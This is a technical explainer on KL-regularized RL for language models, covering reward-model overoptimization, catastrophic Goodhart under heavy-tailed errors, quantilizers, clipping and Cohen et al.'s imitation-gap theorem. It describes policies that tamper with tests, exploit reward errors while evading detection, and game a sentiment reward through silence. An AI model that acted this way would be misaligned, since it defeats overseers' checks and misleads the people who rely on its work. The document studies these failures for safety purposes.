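The best-known measurements of the KL penalty are older and less encouraging. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied how true reward changes as a model optimizes a learned proxy. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in bulk, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the true reward. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

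As optimization went on, the proxy score kept improving while the true score rose, peaked and fell. The true score was close to d(k − m ln d) for reinforcement learning and d(k − m d) for best-of-n, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and k and m are constants fitted to the data. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better true scores. The best-of-n formula, fitted on n up to 1,000, correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

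As the theory predicts, the KL penalty gave a higher proxy score at any given distance from the initial model, but it brought no measurable gain in true reward. The true score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending training early would. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and true reward, Gao and colleagues set it to zero in all their other experiments. They caution that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

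A KL distance that is safe for one method is also not necessarily safe for another. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the base policy in KL than best-of-n did to reach the same proxy score. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either reward, while a very small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially. The 38% example is an extreme case of the second kind.

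### Whether current training keeps the penalty

A KL penalty towards the base model is no longer standard in published recipes for reasoning models. In early 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek's reasoning models, listed a KL coefficient of only 0.001 for one 32-billion-parameter model. Even this weak penalty wasn't tied to the base, because the developers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. If training reached the optimum each time, ten rounds at one β would give the same policy as one round at β/10. With scores between 0 and 1, ten rounds at β = 0.2 would therefore raise the cap from 148 to about 5 × 10²¹.

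Two months later, *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, dropped the penalty, arguing that it isn't necessary because a model learning long chains of reasoning may diverge far from its starting point anyway. *Magistral* (2025), on Mistral AI's reasoning models, adds that keeping a second copy of the model takes computing power. In December, *Olmo 3* (2025) listed the removal as common practice and reported that it caused neither over-optimization nor unstable training. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the penalty because the policy and the reference model wouldn't both fit in the memory of two graphics processors.

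These recipes usually keep clipping, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a set factor over the previous version of the policy, rather than over the base. These increases compound, so with DAPO's upper factor of 1.28, a token can still go from 1% to 50% in about 16 rounds of sampling and updating. Gao and colleagues' algorithm had a similar restraint on each update, and their models still over-optimized, though apparently less than with an explicit KL penalty.

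Other teams still use the penalty, especially when a learned model supplies the score or when forgetting is a concern. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system for assisting peer review, penalizes divergence from a frozen reference with a coefficient of 0.1 to prevent over-optimization. *MechVQA* (2026), on understanding mechanical drawings, uses a coefficient of 0.01 with GRPO and no penalty with two newer algorithms. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that when the coefficient was too small, a model trained to judge answers tended to collapse on a few parts of its benchmarks, such as chat and harmlessness, and showed biases towards some other domains. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO failed without a KL term when rewards were sparse, but the term used in those experiments compared the policy with a recent version of itself rather than with a frozen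 reference.

Experiments that vary the penalty show why developers are reluctant to use a strong one. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used the model from before reinforcement learning as the reference. At the default coefficient of 0.001, the penalty preserved ability and changed little else, while at 0.1 it reduced ability by more than five percentage points. *APO* (2025) found that dropping the penalty improved scores on a reasoning test at most training steps, but the model with the penalty did consistently better on general benchmarks. The paper attributes this to the unpenalized model forgetting earlier knowledge.

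All of this evidence comes from developers who publish their methods. DAPO reports that the makers of leading reasoning models, including OpenAI, conceal key training details, so a buyer can't assume that a commercial model was or wasn't trained with a KL penalty.

Dropping the penalty matters most when the check can be fooled. Suppose a tenth of the base model's attempts at a programming task solve it, and one in 100,000 passes by tampering with the tests. With a very small β, the optimal policy keeps this ratio of solving to tampering, so it tampers about once in 10,000 attempts. With no penalty, every policy that always passes has the same score, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, so one that always tampers does as well as one that always solves the task.

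Training probably wouldn't end up there on this task. In the mathematical model of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a policy trained without the penalty collapses onto the successful strategies that were most likely at the start, which here are the honest ones. But if the task is so hard that the base model solves it only once in a million attempts and tampers once in 100,000, tampering is the likelier way to pass. Training without the penalty then favours tampering, and even the optimal policy with a very small β tampers 91% of the time. At β = 0.2 the optimal policy tampers only about 0.15% of the time, but it also fails the task more than 99% of the time.

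## Heavy-tailed reward errors and the failure of KL penalties

The optimal KL-regularized policy exists only if Z, the average of exp(U/β) under the base distribution γ, is finite. Z is always finite when scores lie between 0 and 1, but many reward models put no limit on the reward. If extreme rewards are not rare enough under γ, Z is infinite for every β and the penalized objective has no maximum. Some policies then earn an enormous proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from γ.

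### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a reward distribution is the probability that the reward exceeds x, for large x. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability eventually falls more slowly than e^(−sx) for every positive s. Otherwise it is light-tailed.

An exponential distribution with a mean of 1 is light-tailed. It exceeds 10 about once in 22,000 draws and 20 about once in 485 million. A bell curve has an even lighter tail. If the reward instead follows a power law, exceeding x with probability x⁻³ for any x of at least 1, it exceeds 10 once in 1,000 draws and 20 once in 8,000. Doubling the threshold always makes exceeding it only eight times rarer.

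If the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, one of them probably accounts for nearly all of it. The proxy utility U is the sum of the true utility V and the reward error X, so when U is very large and X has the heavier tail, X is probably very large too.

Wealth and financial returns are heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post by Thomas Kwa and co-authors, adds cases closer to reinforcement learning. Agents that exploit a bug in a physics simulator often obtain values thousands of times larger than normal, and a person or model rating outputs on an unlimited scale might be manipulated into giving an extremely high rating.

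### Unlimited reward for almost no KL

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that limiting KL divergence does not bound the mean of a heavy-tailed reward. If the original reward distribution is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target and any positive KL divergence, there is another distribution that has a mean above the target and stays within that divergence of the original.

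The construction picks a threshold t and raises the total probability of rewards above t to a fixed multiple of 1/t. It scales up the probabilities of all those rewards by the same factor and scales down the rest.

With the power law above, the mean reward under γ is 1.5, and rewards above t average 1.5t. Suppose a policy raises the probability of exceeding t from t⁻³ to 10/t. Those rewards then contribute (10/t) × 1.5t = 15 to the mean, whatever t is. The rest still contribute about 1.5, so the mean rises to about 16.5. The earlier two-outcome formula gives the KL divergence:

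KL = (10/t) ln(10t²) + (1 − 10/t) ln((1 − 10/t)/(1 − t⁻³)).

| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding t under γ | Under the policy | Mean reward | KL (nats) | Probability ratio above t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 16.5 | 0.151 | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 16.5 | 0.020 | 1 billion |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 16.5 | 0.0024 | 100 billion |

The mean reward stays the same down the table while the KL divergence falls towards zero. Replacing 10 with 1,000 would raise the mean to about 1,500, and a threshold of 10 million would then bring the KL divergence back down to 0.004 nats.

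A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can't do any of this, because it can't make any output more than 100 times as likely as it is under γ. It samples only outputs with rewards above 4.6, so its average reward is 7.0 and its KL divergence is 4.6 nats. The policy in the first row gets more than twice the reward with a thirtieth of the divergence. But if each output with a reward above 1,000 also does a million units of hidden harm, the expected cost is 0.001 under γ, at most 0.1 under the quantilizer and 10,000 under the policy.

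The tail matters because raising a probability from p to 10/t requires a KL divergence of roughly (10/t) × ln(1/p) nats. For the power law, ln(1/p) is 3 ln t, which grows much more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t grows. For the exponential distribution, ln(1/p) is t, so the KL divergence is close to 10 nats at any large threshold. For a bell curve, ln(1/p) grows like t², so the KL divergence rises with the threshold.

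Kwa and colleagues also prove the converse. If the reward is light-tailed under γ, a limit on KL divergence also limits the mean reward, and any gain in the mean over the base level vanishes as the KL divergence goes to zero. The Donsker–Varadhan bound gives the same conclusion.

If true utility V is light-tailed but the error makes the proxy reward U heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the base policy. Their average V is no higher than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The result holds even if the error is not independent of V.

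"Catastrophic" here means losing all the benefit of optimization, but the outcome can be worse. A light upper tail stops V from rising but not from falling. If γ has rare disasters whose size is heavy-tailed, a policy with very little KL divergence from γ can have an arbitrarily large expected loss. The forum post acknowledges that V could even go to minus infinity when it is heavy-tailed.

The result carries over to language models, which usually receive a reward for the finished text. Multiplying each text's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward preserves the relative frequencies of texts with the same reward. The KL divergence between the old and new distributions of texts therefore equals the one between the corresponding distributions of rewards. A policy can produce the new distribution of texts by picking each token with its conditional probability under that distribution,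 given the tokens so far. A KL budget for the whole text therefore doesn't help. Penalizing the KL divergence between occupancy measures, one of the remedies that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, doesn't help either.

### Whether training would find such a policy

The theorem proves that these policies exist, but not that training produces them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, with a fixed β, reward and KL divergence will both keep growing, and V may grow with them.

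They think failure is more likely if the developer holds KL divergence at a set value, as an early implementation of RLHF did. In their toy model, the policy has three adjustable features: the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward, and how large the error is when it does. Training can raise U at the same KL divergence by making the exploits more extreme, offsetting the added divergence by making them rarer or by lowering the quality of the other responses. Once U is mostly error, making exploits rarer reduces U a lot and lowering quality reduces it very little, so training lowers quality.

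Another risky design passes the *average* reward through a function with a ceiling. Once the average is near the ceiling, a policy can improve its objective only by reducing its KL divergence, which moves it towards the bottom of the table above. Limiting each output's reward separately doesn't create this incentive.

Kwa and colleagues also produced the failure in an experiment. They trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, and treated a reward model's score as the true utility. The proxy reward was that score plus a heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the", and the training algorithm adjusted the KL penalty to target a divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more instances of "the" than usual. Later it wrote little except "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion. The experiment shows that the failure can happen when a heavy-tailed error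 is deliberately added to the reward, but not how often real rewards have such errors. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the reward would have prevented the failure.

The policies in the theorem behave like the base policy γ nearly all the time, so they would be hard to detect from their outputs alone, unlike a model that writes "the" over and over. With t = 100,000, a reviewer who reads 10,000 outputs has a 37% chance of seeing nothing unusual.

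One commenter on the forum post objects that the developer also sees the rewards during training, and that a reward rare but large enough to change the policy would stand out as an outlier. The authors accepted the point and changed "impossible" to "difficult" in their claim about detection. They remain concerned about future training methods whose internal rewards people can't observe. The commenter seems right about current training methods. An alert on the largest reward in each batch would take one line of code. Training is also unlikely to sample such an output, since γ produces a reward above 1,000 only once in a billion draws.

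### Quantilizing under the same errors

Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that draws from γ but keeps only outputs whose proxy utility is above some threshold t. This is the threshold version of a quantilizer, so raising t lowers q. They first published the analysis in a 2023 forum post, *when is goodhart catastrophic*, where they explain that they assumed the error was independent of V to show that bad outcomes are possible even then.

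Suppose X and V are independent and X is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. It means that the sum of two draws is about twice as likely as a single draw to exceed any very high value. Suppose also that V has a finite mean and a tail lighter than X's by more than a factor of t. Then, as t rises, the average V of the outputs that pass approaches its average under γ. If instead X's tail is lighter than every exponential and falls smoothly enough, and V has no upper limit, the average V grows without limit.

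In the example in the table below, V follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error follows either the power law from before or a bell curve with the same standard deviation, 0.87.

| q | Probability ratio cap (1/q) | Average V, power-law error | Average V, bell-curve error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 31% | 3.3 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 9.5% | 10 | 1.28 | 1.34 |
| 2.8% | 36 | 1.11 | 1.74 |
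| 1.1% | 92 | 0.77 | 1.99 |
| 0.11% | 940 | 0.31 | 2.53 |
| 0.0001% | 1 million | 0.03 | 3.74 |

The bound of ε/q on expected cost holds in every row, with either kind of error. But with heavy-tailed errors, lowering q below about 10% increases the possible harm and reduces the benefit. The proxy's average keeps rising as q falls, so monitoring it would not reveal the problem.

According to the forum post, one possible remedy for heavy-tailed errors is to cap the probability ratio, as a quantilizer does, and the cap still yields positive utility. The table is consistent with this for any fixed q, and the gain disappears only in the limit as q goes to zero.

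Best-of-n shows the same rise and fall. Kwa and colleagues drew V and X from several distributions, with V having twice the standard deviation of X whenever X's was finite, and returned the best of up to 65,536 draws. With bell-curve errors, V kept rising with n. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, V rose and then fell in all six combinations, and in five of them the decline began at n of around 100 to 1,000. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, V never rose significantly above zero.

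The effect of optimizing the proxy depends on how the tail of the error compares with the tail of V. Similarly, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds that on tasks with checkable answers, best-of-n can keep improving as long as the tail of the correct responses dominates, even if rewards are heavy-tailed overall. A designer can't tell from the proxy alone which tail dominates, so *Whether or Where?* (2026) treats its tail diagnostic for best-of-n as an audit that needs an independent check of the truth.

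### When light tails are enough

Kwa and colleagues state a theorem for KL-regularized training: the average V under the optimal policy π* grows without limit as β falls to zero, provided that X and V are both light-tailed, V has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution. This would mean that a developer with light-tailed errors can optimize as hard as they like.

The formal statement omits the assumption that X and V are independent, although the paper's discussion section says that the theorem needs it. The printed proof doesn't establish the theorem either. It splits the outputs at the median of U and then assumes that the limit is infinite, which is what it is supposed to show.

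Suppose the proxy reward is U = X + V, where X is the error and V is the true value. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy π* multiplies each output's base probability by a factor proportional to exp(U/β) = exp(X/β) × exp(V/β). If X and V are independent under the base distribution, the first factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so the policy gets the same V as it would with a perfect proxy. The error only adds KL divergence. If V is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base distribution, its average under π* is 1/β, which grows without limit as β approaches 0. With β = 0.5 and a normally distributed error with the same spread as V, the average V is 2 and the KL divergence is 4 nats, half of which comes from raising the error.

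This argument requires the averages of exp(X/β) and exp(V/β) to be finite for every β, which light tails don't guarantee. Suppose the error is exponential with mean 1 and V independently follows the same bell curve, so both are light-tailed. The average V rises only to 1 as β falls towards 1, and no optimal policy exists when β is 1 or below. The theorem requires tails lighter than every exponential, as in the version for conditioning on high reward.

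Independence is the harder condition to meet. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which V follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The error follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V, and the proxy has a correlation of 0.52 with V under γ, so it would seem reasonable in ordinary tests. But nearly all the highest proxy scores come from outputs whose V is between −1 and 1, because only those have errors.

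The paper gives 0 as the limit of the average V as the threshold rises, but the limit is 1, because an output with V near 1 needs a smaller error to pass the threshold than one with V near −1. At a threshold of 10, the average is already about 0.6. The example still works, because the average V approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. The average V also goes to 1 under π* as β goes to zero, so the theorem is false as printed. If the noisy range is between −2 and −1 instead, the average V goes to −1, and optimization makes the outcome worse than the base policy even though every tail is light.

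*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) works out two cases in which the error depends on the goal. In one, the goal and the error are jointly normal, and the goal has the larger variance. The average goal then keeps rising with the proxy, even though the correlation between them among the highest-scoring cases goes to zero. This result is less reassuring than it sounds because it relies on joint normality, which makes the average goal a linear function of the proxy. A proxy that tracks the goal among ordinary cases must then also track it among extreme ones. The noisy-range example breaks that assumption, and real reward models may too.

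In their other case, the goal is exponential with mean 1, and large errors tend to come with a low goal. If the error exceeds x with probability x⁻², the average goal is 0.01 among cases where the error exceeds 10. As the proxy rises, the average goal goes to zero, its lowest possible value. If the goal and error were independent, it would only fall back to its mean of 1. Majka and El-Mhamdi also find that the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a lighter tail isn't always safer.

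Kwa and colleagues also use dependence to explain why Gao and colleagues found that true reward rose and then fell as models optimized a learned proxy. Kwa and colleagues' measurements suggested that reward models are light-tailed, and their theorem implies that light-tailed, independent errors don't cause such a fall. They think the error and the true utility are probably related, because a policy that seeks out high errors may produce features that people dislike. Alternatively, they note, a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or the OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues used might have had heavy-tailed errors even if open ones don't. The noisy-range example shows that dependence alone could be enough to cause the fall.

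### What the tail measurements found

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha, by scoring 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 7B-chat.

| Reward model | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 30,000 random sequences | Close to a bell curve |
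| Starling 7B-alpha | 30,000 random sequences | Ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 16,000 written by Llama 7B-chat | Close to a bell curve |

Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also ran a search that repeatedly altered an input to raise Starling's score. The highest-scoring input got 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, and Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that used this input 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, for a KL divergence of about 13 nats, whereas the theorem describes enormous gains for very little KL divergence.

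These results are mild evidence that open reward models of that generation had light tails, but they don't rule out a heavy tail among very rare texts. If a reward model's scores followed a bell curve except for huge scores on one text in a million, a sample of 30,000 texts would include none of them 97% of the time. The first row of the KL table involves even rarer rewards, which γ produces once in a billion draws. The search adds some evidence, but it explored only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

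The researchers also measured the tail of the reward, but the theorems about V concern the error. They argue that a light-tailed reward strongly suggests a light-tailed error, because a heavy tail in the error would show up in the reward unless another heavy tail cancelled it. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish independence. A light-tailed error can still be concentrated on bad outputs, as in the noisy-range example.

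Estimating the shape of a tail is also difficult. Kwa and colleagues used the Hill estimator, which averages how far the largest values exceed a cutoff on a logarithmic scale. For a heavy-tailed sample, the estimate should settle at a steady positive value as the cutoff changes. For Starling on random tokens, the estimate was about 0.20 at high cutoffs but fluctuated at lower ones. A steady 0.20 would mean that the reward exceeds x with probability roughly x⁻⁵. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) explains that using only the most extreme values reduces the estimator's bias but increases its variance, because so few values remain.

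*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily such estimates mislead. Zhou measured the tail index of the toxicity scores a classifier gave to four language models' outputs. The index is positive for power laws, zero for tails like the exponential's, and negative for distributions with an upper limit.

Adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but the difference was only 0.009 with 30,000. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models takes at least 31,400 prompts per model. The scale of the classifier's scores also affects the index. On the original scale of 0 to 1, it was between 0.9 and 1.2, which looks extremely heavy-tailed. After Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale, it was between −0.18 and 0. Zhou points out that Kwa and colleagues didn't fit a standard tail distribution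 or check systematically that its parameters were stable. Without those steps, an analysis can miss a heavy tail as well as falsely detect one.

More recent work partly supports the original finding. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that common open reward models often look light-tailed on the kinds of prompts they were built for. But when the team trained a policy under a KL penalty to exploit weaknesses in a reward model, the rewards had a much heavier upper tail than a bell curve. Optimizing against a reward model tests it more severely than random sampling does, so a developer shouldn't assume that a tail that looks light before training will stay light.

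### Penalties that respond to extreme ratios

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence. For an order α above 1, this is ln(E[r^(α − 1)]) / (α − 1), where r is the policy's probability for an action divided by the base distribution's, and the average is over actions drawn from the policy. It approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2. As α grows without limit, it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio, which a quantilizer caps. In the power-law example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 11.5 nats at t = 1,000 to 16.1 at t = 100,000, while the KL divergence falls.

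They prove that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the average reward if the reward's tail falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ, up to a scale factor. Such tails are heavy when θ is below 1. The theorem doesn't cover power laws, which have heavier tails than any of these. For the x⁻³ tail, Hölder's inequality, a generalization of Cauchy–Schwarz, still gives a limit if α is above 1.5. Capping the probability ratio gives a limit whenever the average reward under the base distribution is finite.

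To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small reward model and used a stronger reward model as the true reward. They made the proxy heavy-tailed by raising the absolute value of each score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. Under the KL penalty, the true reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the base, while under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 it rose and levelled off.

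The comparison isn't entirely equal because the experiment used the same β for every order. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the higher-order penalties were also stronger. Still, the experiment illustrates a difference between KL-regularized training and quantilizing. Raising scores to a power doesn't change their order, so a quantilizer or best-of-n would choose the same outputs before and after the change. The change can matter for KL-regularized training because it can turn a light tail into a heavy one.

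### Bounded rewards and their price

The simplest remedy is to bound each output's reward above and below. A bounded reward can't be heavy-tailed, and it restores the cap of exp(R/β) on the probability ratio. Developers who score answers as pass or fail already do this.

A function that squeezes rewards into a fixed range but keeps their order still ranks the outputs with the largest errors highest, so a small β will lead the policy to them. Clipping instead makes all rewards above the limit equal. In the example of V with a power-law error, clipping U at 3 makes the optimal policy approach a 9.5%-quantilizer as β falls to zero, with an average V of 1.28. Clipping at 10 leads to a 0.11%-quantilizer, with an average V of 0.31. The clipping level therefore determines q, and a developer who sets it too high loses most of the benefit.

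Clipping stops the reward from greatly overstating a gain, but Kwa and colleagues warn that it can create a new error when the true reward is heavy-tailed. Suppose a trading strategy earns 1,000 dollars on 99 days out of 100 and loses 200,000 dollars on the other, for an average loss of 1,010 dollars a day. If the developer clips losses at 10,000 dollars, the reward understates the large loss, so the strategy appears to earn 890 dollars a day and training will favour it.

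Clipping does little harm when nothing beyond the limits matters to the designer. Researchers who train agents on Atari games have long clipped changes in the score to between −1 and 1. Clipping is a poor choice for a trading agent, because much of what its designer needs is for it to avoid rare large losses. Clipping only the gains at least keeps those losses in the score.

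## When the base policy is a learned imitation

Clipping the reward limits how far training can push a policy from the base distribution γ. But if γ is a learned imitation of trusted people, the designer also needs it to be close to their actual behaviour, τ. The earlier calculations with δ and r showed how much harm a small gap between γ and τ can allow. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell argue that a careful Bayesian imitator always leaves such a gap, and that a capable reward-seeking policy can use it. They released the paper in 2024, and a version with the same abstract appeared in July 2025 in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

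### Two small distances and an infinite one

Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, so two towns that are each within 10 kilometres of a third are within 20 kilometres of each other. KL divergence does not, so a policy π can be infinitely far from τ even when both are very close to γ.

The paper illustrates this with coins. Suppose the trusted coin τ never lands heads, the imitation γ lands heads 1% of the time, and the policy π lands heads 2% of the time. The KL divergence of τ from γ is 0.010 nats, and that of π from γ is 0.004 nats. The KL divergence of π from τ is infinite, because π sometimes lands heads and τ never does. If γ instead lands heads one time in a million and π two times in a million, the first two divergences are nearly zero, but the third is still infinite.

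If heads stands for crashing the market, a designer who has measured both distances and found them small still can't conclude that the agent will avoid a crash, even if the traders always do. Ordinary imitation training doesn't solve this, because its loss barely increases when the imitation gives a small probability to actions people never take.

### What a Bayesian imitator can't rule out

The coin example shows that the gap can exist, and the paper's main theorem shows that it must exist for one idealized imitator. The theorem also bounds the penalty a policy incurs by exploiting the gap.

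The imitator is Solomonoff induction, a Bayesian predictor whose hypotheses are all the computer programs that might be producing the data. Each program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of its length, which favors short programs. The predictor then shifts weight towards programs that predicted the data well. No computer can run it exactly, but theorists use it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction.

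The theorem applies when something *unprecedented* happens, meaning an event that has not occurred anywhere in the history so far. Suppose the traders' record contains no day on which a certain share index stood above 100,000, and the index now passes that level. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take any program that might describe the traders. Write a second program that copies the first until the index passes 100,000 and from then on pursues the highest possible profit.
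2. The second program is longer than the first only by the instructions for recognizing the event, defining profit, searching for a plan and stopping once a plan reaches some target score. Call this extra length N bits. It is the same whichever program you started with.
3. The second program's starting weight is therefore at least 2⁻ᴺ times the first's.
4. The event has never happened before, so the two programs made identical predictions about the whole record. No amount of that data can favour one over the other.
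5. Do this for every program. When the event arrives, the profit-seeking versions together hold more than 2⁻ᴺ of the imitator's total weight.

The imitator's probability for any course of action is a weighted average of the probabilities its programs give, and the profit-seeker's weight is at least 2⁻ᴺ. The imitator's probability is therefore at least 2⁻ᴺ times the profit-seeker's. A policy that behaves exactly like the profit-seeker thus has a KL divergence from γ of at most N × ln 2 nats, or about 0.69 nats per bit.

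With N = 20, the total divergence is at most 13.9 nats, whether the agent takes a hundred actions or a million. The objective may have to specify when counting stops, and a later stopping time can take a few more bits to write down, but the number of extra bits grows at most logarithmically with the horizon. Averaged over 1,000 steps, 13.9 nats is 0.0139 per step. Over 100,000 steps it is 0.00014, which would look like near-perfect imitation to anyone monitoring the average divergence per step.

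The event doesn't need to be happening when the agent starts. KL divergence adds up over time, so a policy can imitate γ exactly and save its whole KL budget for the first suitable moment. The paper points out that this works for any objective that doesn't require urgent action.

The theorem's main weakness is the size of N, which includes the length of a program that can plan, written in whatever language the imitator uses. The paper treats that length as an unspecified constant. If N is 20, an ordinary budget allows unrestrained optimization. If N is 300, the profit-seeker uses 208 nats, and a budget of 20 nats allows it only about a tenth of the time.

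### Why more data helps so little

More data improves the imitator in familiar situations. Programs that misbehave on quiet trading days, for example, have made wrong predictions about such days, so the imitator gives them less weight. But records from before an event, however many there are, cannot count against a program that misbehaves only after it.

A larger record leaves fewer simple events untried, but the paper proves that this happens extremely slowly. Its example is the event that the clock reaches time step T, which is about as complex as the number T. However long the record is, there are always larger numbers with short descriptions, such as 10¹⁰⁰. The complexity of the simplest event still to come therefore eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, even the logarithm of the logarithm of the logarithm of the record's length.

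That result covers events at any future time, and the clock may take a very long time to reach 10¹⁰⁰. Real agents won't have to wait so long, because simple new events happen constantly, such as the first trade of a new year or the first order for a newly listed company. An agent could also create a new event by writing something nobody in the record wrote, and that text would add to its KL divergence from the base policy only once.

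In a new situation, the agent may be able to work out what earns reward even if the imitator can't work out what normal behaviour looks like, because goals often carry over to new situations better than behaviour does. Curing malaria would be recognizable as a success even if no demonstrator would have taken any of the steps towards it. The theorem also doesn't require the imitator to extrapolate badly. Even if the imitator puts 99.9999% of its weight on sensible behaviour, the remaining 0.0001% is enough for the policy.

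### A quantilizer has the same problem

The paper states its theorem for KL divergence, but its proof gives the stronger result that the profit-seeker's probability of taking any course of action is at most 2ᴺ times the imitator's. The failure can therefore also occur under a cap on the probability ratio, not only under a KL penalty.

Suppose a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ᴺ ranks whole plans drawn from this imitator. The profit-seeking programs supply at least 2⁻ᴺ of the imitator's plans. The top 2⁻ᴺ of all plans must score at least as well on average as any other slice of the same size, including one drawn from the profit-seeking programs. The quantilizer's expected proxy utility is therefore at least as high as the profit-seeker's, and if the highest-scoring plans are harmful, it will choose harmful plans.

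With a larger q, the quantilizer keeps its earlier advantage over a KL budget. The table covers the case where γ gives the profit-seeker exactly the guaranteed minimum of 2⁻ᴺ.

| Extra length N | Probability under γ | KL cost of always optimizing | Highest probability with a 20-nat budget | Highest probability for a 0.01-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 in a million | 13.9 nats | 100% | 0.01% |
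| 50 bits | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 34.7 nats | 60% | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 300 bits | 5 × 10⁻⁹¹ | 208 nats | 10% | 5 × 10⁻⁸⁹ |

The bound of ε/q still holds, but the base distribution includes the profit-seeker, so ε has to include its expected damage. If the profit-seeker does a billion dollars of damage and N is 20, it adds about 1,000 dollars to ε. An estimate of ε from the traders' conduct or from 10,000 draws would almost certainly miss this.

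### A teacher who stops talking

The researchers also looked for the failure in a real language model. Their agent plays a teacher in a written conversation with a student. Mixtral's base model, trained only to predict text, writes the student's lines and also serves as the agent's base policy. After each student reply, a separate sentiment model scores how positive the reply sounds, from 0 to 1, and the agent receives that score as its reward. The episode ends when the transcript reaches 256 tokens.

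They first tried the usual method, a fixed KL penalty on each token, and couldn't get it to work. When the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent learned nothing. They therefore built a policy network with a hard KL budget for the whole episode. At each token, the network sets what share of the remaining budget to use. Training lasted six million steps, and the budget rose from zero to its final value over the first three million.

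They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. They discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others, which they took to mean that training hadn't optimized it enough.

The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, so a run of silent exchanges fits many of these rewards into 256 tokens. The agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more exchanges. Both changes add most of their KL divergence in the first few replies. After several silent turns, the base model predicts another one, so continuing adds almost none. The 10-nat limit was too small for agents to change the spacing or stay completely silent, but they used almost all of it to move towards silence, with moderate success.

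The researchers then had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the transcript from the less optimized agent, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Pair | Less optimized agent judged better | Less optimized agent judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% ± 3.6 | 96.0% ± 2.2 |
| Base model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% ± 4.1 | 71.0% ± 5.1 |
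| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% ± 4.3 | 85.7% ± 4.0 |

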